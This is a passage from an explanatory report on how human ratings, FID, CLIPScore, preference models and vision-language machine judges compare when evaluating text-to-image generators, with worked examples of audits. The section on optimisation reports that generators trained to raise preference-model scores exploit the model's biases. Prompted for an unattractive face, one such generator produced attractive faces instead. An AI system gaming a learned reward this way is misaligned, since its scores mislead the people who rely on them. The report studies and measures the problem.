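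Editing one feature can separate the two explanations. Suppose a researcher repairs the violinist's six-fingered hand and changes nothing else. The prompt doesn't mention her fingers, so the image matches it as well as before. If a new group of raters gives the repaired image a higher alignment score, the hand must have influenced raters' answers about the prompt.

Researchers who ask about each criterion separately can also define the criteria so that one fault doesn't count twice. Yu and colleagues told their raters to lower an image's quality score only for visible defects such as blur or distortion, not for factual errors alone. A sharp, well-drawn diagram of a lens bending light the wrong way could therefore still get full marks for quality. Raters gave a separate score for overall satisfaction, and the error could lower that score substantially.

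Researchers can go further and separate the tasks by criterion. In Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen's benchmark, all the questions in one session concerned the same criterion. *TASTE* used a different set of 80 prompts for each of its nine criteria, so no designer judged the same image on two of them. This prevents an answer on one criterion from carrying over to the next, but the researchers can't compare a designer's verdicts on colour and typography for a single image. It also doesn't stop an image's colours from influencing a designer who is judging its typography.

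Asking raters separate questions clearly has some effect, because the order of the generators changed with the question in both the Rapidata benchmark and the portrait votes collected by Klassert and colleagues. If raters had just repeated their overall impression, the rankings would have been the same. Neither study measured how much that impression still influenced the answers.

### Differences between groups of voters

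The portrait votes differ by language, but this may not reflect a difference in taste between countries. DALL-E 3 came last of five generators for matching the prompt in English-language comparisons and first of four in German-language ones. Visitors who chose German also saw different images, made from German prompts. DALL-E 3 automatically rewrites prompts and translates German ones into English, so its images may have matched the German prompts better than the other generators' images did. The German votes also averaged only about 35 for each pair of generators, and the site collected no personal information about its visitors. To test for a difference in taste, researchers would have to show the same images, with translated prompts, to people in both countries.

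Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen compared their voters' locations with the world's population and found that Africa was overrepresented and Asia slightly underrepresented. They also reported the voters' ages and genders, but they published one ranking for everybody, which doesn't show whether voters in different regions disagreed strongly or not at all.

The evidence that raters differ in skill is stronger than the evidence that they differ in taste. Besides the age gap that Kim and Kim found with portraits, *Judging AI-generated paintings* found that people's ability to tell AI paintings from human ones varied significantly with their art education. A result from art students may therefore not hold for the public, even if both groups see the same pictures under the same conditions.

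A stratified sample deals with known differences by recruiting a fixed number of people from each group. If the votes have already been collected, researchers can weight them instead. Suppose 800 voters are under 35 and 200 are older, but the two groups are equally large in the population of interest. Generator A wins 60% of the younger people's votes and 40% of the older people's. Its raw win rate is 56%, but it falls to 50% when the two groups are weighted equally.

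Weighting makes the result less precise, because the 200 older people now supply half of it. If everyone cast one vote, the weighted result would be about as precise as an unweighted one from 640 people, so recruiting 500 from each group in the first place is better. Weighting also corrects only for characteristics that the researchers recorded. If the older people who visit a voting site are mostly AI enthusiasts, giving them more weight won't make them typical of their age group.

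### Crowds compared with experts

To compare a crowd with experts fairly, researchers need to give both groups the same images, question and viewing conditions. *Organic or Diffused* (2024) is a useful example. Crowd workers, professional artists and expert artists each judged whether a human or an AI had made 20 images, drawn at random from the same pool of 670. Because they shared a pool, differences in accuracy between the groups probably don't come from the images. However, the task was to detect AI art, and someone who is good at that may not share other people's taste in images.

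Experts don't necessarily agree on quality. The designers in *TASTE* had 4 to 10 years of experience and earned about $90 an hour, far more than crowd workers usually get, yet their agreement on overall preference was low, with an alpha of about 0.19. Their answers had roughly twice as much consistent signal on typography and spatial accuracy as on colour harmony. When they flagged content that the prompt hadn't called for, the share of images they marked as having a major problem ranged from 3% to 26% depending on the designer. The study didn't include crowd workers for comparison.

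*The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) collected about 15,000 judgements from creative professionals and likewise found that the professionals agreed on some aspects of the work but not others. A few experts are therefore a poor substitute for a crowd on matters of taste, but they are more useful for questions with checkable answers.

Agreement between experts also sets a realistic target for a crowd. Suppose the crowd's majority matches an expert's choice on 70% of image pairs. If two experts match each other on only 72%, the crowd predicts an expert's choices nearly as well as another expert would. If the experts match on 95%, as they might when counting fingers, the crowd falls well short of the target.

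## Comparing human judgements with automatic measures and machine judges

Researchers test automatic measures against people's answers, much as they test a crowd's answers against those of experts. They make this comparison in several ways, and a measure can do well by one and badly by another.

### Three ways to compare a measure with people

**Correlation over models** compares each generator's average score from people with its average score from the measure, while **correlation over images** compares the two scores for each image. Both run from −1 to 1, and many papers use Spearman's version, which depends only on the order of the scores. **Accuracy on pairs** is the share of image pairs in which the measure gives the higher score to the image that people preferred, and guessing would get 50%.

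Suppose three generators each make one image for each of three prompts. People score the images from 1 to 5, and an automatic measure scores them from 0 to 100.

| Prompt | Generator A: people, measure | Generator B: people, measure | Generator C: people, measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5, 50 | 3, 60 | 1, 30 |
| Bicycle | 3, 80 | 5, 50 | 2, 60 |
| Violinist | 4, 80 | 1, 70 | 3, 60 |
| Average | 4, 70 | 3, 60 | 2, 50 |

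The human and automatic averages put the generators in the same order and at the same relative distances, so their correlation across generators is 1. Across the nine individual images, the correlation is only 0.11. The automatic measure agrees with human judgements on five of the nine pairs of images made from the same prompt, which is barely better than chance.

Averaging cancels the measure's errors on single images. Such a measure could help a developer choose a generator, but it would be useless for picking the best of four images or finding images with badly drawn hands. A perfect correlation over three generators is weak evidence, since a random ranking would match people's ranking one time in six.

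*PixelBench* (2026) tests how well language models create pixel art. A machine judge's ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.958 with the ranking by ten human raters, almost as high as the 0.980 between two random halves of the raters. But the machine's agreement with people on single judgements was only about 0.55.

### How FID and CLIPScore compared with people

The best-known early evidence against FID is weaker than it first appears. Zhou and colleagues compared FID with HYPE error rates for six sets of generated faces and found a correlation of −0.029, where −1 would be ideal because lower FID is better. But this result is mostly due to one set, StyleGAN's 64-pixel faces, which fooled people most often and had by far the worst FID (131.7, compared with 2.5 for ProGAN). Without that set, the correlation would have been −0.80. Across three GANs and five kinds of object, the correlation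 was −0.28.

The measures conflict partly because FID also measures variety. Zhou and colleagues tested StyleGAN's large face images with and without truncation, a setting that makes images more typical and less varied. Truncation raised people's error rate from 19.0% to 27.6% but worsened FID from 4.4 to 13.8. Raters can't see the loss of variety, so both results may be right.

Variety is a less convincing explanation for what Otani and colleagues found with captions from COCO.

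| Images | Fidelity, people | FID (lower is better) | Alignment, people | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 3.09 | 32.19 | 4.35 | 0.78 |
| GLIDE | 2.56 | 39.80 | 2.96 | 0.68 |
| CogView2 | 2.19 | 29.57 | 3.55 | 0.68 |
| LAFITE | 1.77 | 34.46 | 3.73 | 0.82 |
| Real photographs | 4.49 | – | 4.78 | 0.76 |

CogView2 had the best FID of the four generators, but people ranked it third for fidelity and Stable Diffusion first. Across the four, the rank correlation between FID and human judgements of fidelity is exactly zero. CogView2's images had more visible artifacts than Stable Diffusion's, including irregular textures that FID did not capture.

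CLIPScore rated images from LAFITE and Stable Diffusion above the real photographs, although people thought the photographs matched the captions best. LAFITE's developers had used CLIP in its training, which in effect optimised it for the metric. Stable Diffusion's training had no such objective, so its high score points to a limit of CLIPScore itself.

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, traced part of FID's problems to the Inception network's training on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into categories. They lowered FID substantially, without improving the images, by making the mix of categories in the generated set more like that in the real set. This can also happen by accident. FastGAN, a generator that used a network already trained on ImageNet, had an FID comparable to StyleGAN2's, although people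 judged its images worse.

### A test with 41 generators

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, ran a much larger comparison. They produced 100,000 images with each of 41 generators. Other researchers had trained each generator on one of four collections: small photographs of objects, larger ones from ImageNet, faces, and bedrooms. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 answers in a test based on the untimed version of HYPE.

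None of the 17 automatic measures correlated strongly with people's error rates. Diffusion models made the most realistic images in three of the four collections and matched GANs on faces, yet GANs often had better FID scores. The researchers found that the diffusion models had not gained realism by sacrificing variety.

Stein and colleagues blamed the Inception network for the conflict between FID and human ratings. In portraits, the regions that most influenced FID were typically outside the face, and in bedrooms they centred on a single object. Replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network trained on photographs without category labels, resolved the conflict. This is the best evidence for replacing Inception, but they chose DINOv2 using the same human data that had exposed the problem. The generators they tested also predate the text-to-image models of 2026, so DINOv2's agreement with human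 ratings may not hold for those.

Using a newer network doesn't automatically make a measure better. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) notes that measures based on SimCLRv2, another network trained without labels, had almost no correlation with human judgements. Current papers often report several measures. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) reports FID, a version of FID based on DINOv2, and CMMD, which uses CLIP. One of the generators it tests works in a space built on DINOv2's features, so the paper treats CMMD as the more independent measure for that generator, a sensible precaution given LAFITE's CLIPScore.

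### Preference models

Another approach is to train a model on people's choices. A preference model takes an image and its prompt and gives a score that should be higher for images people would pick. What it learns depends on what the people were asked, and Mannering and colleagues describe three quite different sets of instructions:

- **Pick-a-Pic**, the data behind PickScore, has people click on whichever of two images they personally prefer.
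- **HPD**, the data behind the HPS series, has them rank four images by a mixture of aesthetic appeal, alignment and image quality.
- **ImageRewardDB**, the data behind ImageReward, has them rank four images by alignment, fidelity and harmlessness, after describing the images and rating their quality.

The usual training method applies the Bradley–Terry formula to single images instead of generators. The formula uses two images' scores to calculate P, the probability of the choice people made. Training aims to reduce the loss, −ln(P). If the chosen image scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.7, P is 62% and the loss is 0.47. With the scores reversed, P would be 38% and the loss 0.97, so training would raise the chosen image's score and lower the other's.

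If 70% of people choose the first image in a pair, a preference model's average loss is lowest when it scores that image 0.85 higher than the second, which corresponds to a 70% chance of being chosen. The model can therefore, in principle, learn how divided people are. In practice, most pairs have few votes, so the model has to generalise from similar images. It also learns whatever else influenced the votes.

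### What optimisation does to the scores

Developers use preference models to filter training data, select the best of several images and train generators. In training, the generator makes an image, the preference model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the generator to raise future scores. The algorithm cannot distinguish a real improvement from a change that merely exploits a weakness in the preference model. As the scores rise, they therefore become less reliable evidence that people would like the images.

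Mannering and colleagues found in a user study that people rank attractive faces higher for quality. They also looked for this bias in five preference models. They edited 100 portraits with software that strengthens or weakens one facial feature at a time, producing 16,000 images across 40 features and four strengths. They then measured how closely each model's scores followed the strength of each edit.

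| Preference model | Correlation with attractiveness | Attractiveness's place among 40 features |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st, almost tied with a pointy nose |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |

Attractiveness wasn't among the top five features for CLIP or for an aesthetic predictor that hadn't been trained on human preferences, which suggests the bias came from the preference data. ImageReward's lower figure fits its instructions, which put the least weight on personal taste, but the models also differ in other ways. ImageReward had a different bias, as its scores fell most when eyes became narrower (−0.39).

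Editing could have improved the images in other ways, so the researchers also tested HPSv3 on real photographs. Its scores correlated more weakly with attractiveness there, at 0.35 in each of two collections, and attractive people may also have had better photographs, as in the user study.

The experiments with generators are more alarming. The researchers gave PixArt-α, a text-to-image model, the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its starting noise in 20 steps to raise the images' scores on HPSv2.1, a preference model. The average score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, while the faces' predicted attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. The images scored higher even though they no longer showed what the prompt asked for. In a separate test, training Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise the same score made its faces more attractive, younger and more often female.

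Subtracting the part of each score that attractiveness predicts can reduce the bias. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this lowered the correlation between attractiveness and the HPSv3 score from 0.33 to 0.09. But subtraction corrects only a bias that someone has already found and can measure. A developer who trains a generator with a preference model should test the result with new human votes, on questions that weren't used to train the preference model.

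### What machine judges do well

A machine judge is a general vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, used to rate or compare images in place of people. It needs no training on preferences. The developer supplies the image, the prompt, a question and usually written criteria, and the model returns a score or a verdict. When *PixelBench* added criteria for each category of task, agreement with people rose from 0.532 to 0.544, and adding a reference image raised it to 0.557. These gains are small compared with the 95% interval around the last figure, which runs from 0.520 to 0.593.

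Machine judges come closest to people on narrow questions with a checkable answer. *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether generators could depict things that had only just appeared in the news, such as a new car or football kit. On 100 images, its machine judge and human annotators agreed 98% of the time on whether the right object appeared and 94.5% on whether the scene matched the request. For the first question, the judge had a photograph of the real object for comparison. With only 100 images, the true rate of agreement on the object could be as low as about 93%. The judge didn't have to assess beauty or subtle flaws, so the figures don't measure agreement on those.

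*Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between Gemini-3-Flash's scores and human ratings on a broader set of 500 images. Agreement was strongest when the main errors were missing object features, and weaker when the result depended on lettering and fine layout.

Eldesokey and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave AI models the same annotation tasks as people. The models' answers correlated moderately to strongly with people's on most questions about the content of an image, but much more weakly on aesthetic quality and camera properties, such as whether a picture is a close-up. Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model, did about as well as ChatGPT-5, so a developer may not need the most expensive judge. For artifacts, the team used a specialised detector because the language models couldn't mark flaws with a brush. The detector's agreement with people was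 relatively low. It had been trained on images from older generators, whose flaws probably looked different.

### Where machine judges fail

Like crowd workers, machine judges are better at detecting that an image is flawed than at identifying the flaw. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) tested 20 vision-language models on 950 images with questions about visible artifacts. The strongest model flagged 99.37% of the flawed images but answered all four questions about the flaw correctly for only 53.26% of them. This standard is strict, since a model with 85% accuracy on each question would meet it about half the time if its errors were independent. Still, a developer who used such answers to decide what to fix would often fix the wrong problem.

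The models that caught the most flaws also tended to report flaws that weren't there. If 20 of 100 images are flawed, a model that flags 99% of the flawed images and 30% of the clean ones will flag about 44 images, and most of those (24) will be clean.

Zhao and colleagues compared 23 models with five experts on questions about generated images. Gemini-3-Pro scored highest, about eight points above the best expert, but its lead depended heavily on the subject. On image quality, it scored 60% and the best expert scored 66%. On aesthetics, it scored 51%, barely above the 48% for random guessing. An open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 75% on image quality, so overall score is a poor guide to choosing a judge for a single criterion.

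Models in this test weren't shown the prompts, but they still tended to give the answer that would have been right if the image had matched its prompt. On images that didn't match, their accuracy was about ten points lower on average, and 89% of their wrong answers fit the prompt. The 89% exaggerates the tendency, because about two thirds of the benchmark's questions had only two options, so any wrong answer to those questions had to fit the prompt. The lower accuracy could also mean that these images were harder. But a model biased towards answering that a hand has five fingers could easily miss a sixth, so researchers should test a judge on images with known flaws before using it to assess anatomy.

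Adding more machine judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and three machine judges decided which of two images expressed a value more strongly, or whether the two were about the same. The machines agreed with one another on 74% of the pairs, and the people agreed with one another on 54%. Yet the machines' majority verdict matched the people's less well (kappa 0.15) than the best single judge did (0.30). Most people saw no real difference in 30 of the 60 pairs, while the machines' majority called only five pairs equal. When the people favoured one image, the machines chose the same one in 22 of 30 cases. Judges like these would pick a winner between generators that people consider equal.

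*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compared generators trained to raise a score with generators that had not had this training. The latter made 16 images per prompt, and a vision-language model picked the best. Human checks showed that two machine judges from different families shared another weakness, as both were too lenient towards the picked images.

Using a machine judge to select images can make its scores less reliable, because it also selects wrong images that it mistakes for correct ones. Suppose a generator gets a hard prompt right 10% of the time, and a judge passes every correct image and 10% of the wrong ones. The judge passes 19% of unselected images, nine points more than the share that are correct. If the same judge picks one passing image out of 16, it will find one 97% of the time, but only about 51% of the final images will be correct. A second judge that makes the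 same mistakes will also pass the wrong images that the first one selected.

### The limit set by disagreement among people

Disagreement among people limits a machine judge's score, just as disagreement among experts limits a crowd's. Even a judge that always gave the average opinion of the whole population would not match a small group of raters perfectly, because the group's average contains chance error. The highest correlation such a judge could expect is

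highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the human average)

With three raters per image, Otani and colleagues' alignment ratings had a reliability of about 0.73 on COCO captions and 0.41 on DrawBench. This limits a judge's expected correlation with the ratings to about 0.86 on COCO and 0.64 on DrawBench, so a correlation of 0.60 would be very good on DrawBench but poor on COCO. When people choose between two images and 70% prefer the same one, a judge that always picks the majority's favourite will match only 70% of individual votes.

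In *PixelBench*, individual raters' agreement with the others ranged from 0.465 to 0.649 and averaged 0.578, so the machine's 0.554 was within the human range. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, the best machine judge's kappa of 0.30 equalled the kappa between two people, but the machine was compared with the majority verdict, which is usually easier to match than one person's answer. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues also report that machine judges sometimes matched or exceeded the agreement between people when ranking images, scoring up to 0.79 on a measure of how often two rankings agree. They still needed people to mark which objects or areas were wrong.

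For a model that predicts human judgements, matching the rate at which people agree with each other can be a low standard. In *Approximating Human Judgment of Generated Image Quality*, Kolchinski, Zhou and colleagues (2019) trained a simple model to predict whether a Mechanical Turk worker would call a generated face real. On StyleGAN's faces, the model was right 66.4% of the time, while two workers agreed only 58.9% of the time. But about 62% of the workers' answers were "real", so always predicting "real" would also have beaten the workers' agreement rate. The trained model was only about four percentage points more accurate than that.

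Researchers should collect ten or more ratings for each image used to test a machine judge. More ratings raise the limit on how closely the judge can match human ratings, so a low score is more clearly due to the judge's errors. They should also report the score of a trivial rule, such as always giving the most common answer.

### Dividing the work

Machines are best suited to large numbers of narrow questions with checkable answers, such as whether a cat is present or a sign has the right words, once a test on similar images has shown that their answers match people's. People should judge beauty and subtle flaws, and compare generators of similar quality. They should also make the final comparison whenever a developer has used a machine judge or preference model to train a generator or select its images.

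Even for suitable questions, people should audit a random sample of the machine's answers. The audit makes it possible to correct the machine's overall estimate:

corrected rate = machine's rate on all images + (people's rate − machine's rate on the audited images)

Suppose a machine judge rates 81% of 10,000 images as matching their prompts. The researcher draws 400 at random and has three people judge each one without seeing the machine's rating. By majority vote, people pass 308 of them (77%), while the machine passed 328 (82%). The machine's pass rate on this sample was five points too high, so the corrected rate for the full set is 81 − 5 = 76%.

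The margin of error depends on how often the machine's verdicts differ from the human ones. Suppose they differ on 44 of the 400 images, 32 that only the machine passed and 12 that only the people passed. The margin is then about 3.2 points, compared with 4.1 for the 400 human verdicts alone. Reaching 3.2 points without the machine would take about 660 images. If the verdicts differed on only 2% of images, equally often in each direction, the margin would be about 1.4 points, and reaching that without the machine would take about 3,500 images. Without the audit, the machine's 81% would have been five points too high, with an apparent margin of under one point.

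At 25 seconds per rating and $12 an hour, the 1,200 human ratings would cost about $100 before fees. A researcher comparing generators needs a separate audit for each one. If the machine judge scores one generator five points too high and another one point too high, applying the same correction to both would leave a false difference of four points.

The audit sample has to be random, because checking only images with low machine confidence scores would miss the mistakes the machine makes with high scores. If flaws are rare, a simple random sample may contain very few, so it is more efficient to sample flagged and unflagged images separately. Suppose a machine flags 100 of 1,000 images as flawed. People check all 100 and confirm 60, then check a random 150 of the other 900 and find flaws in six, or 4%. That implies that the machine missed about 36 flawed images and that the total is about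 96, or 9.6%. The machine's figure of 10% was almost right, but only because its 40 false alarms nearly balanced the flawed images it missed. A new version of the judge or the generator could change that balance, so either one requires a new audit.
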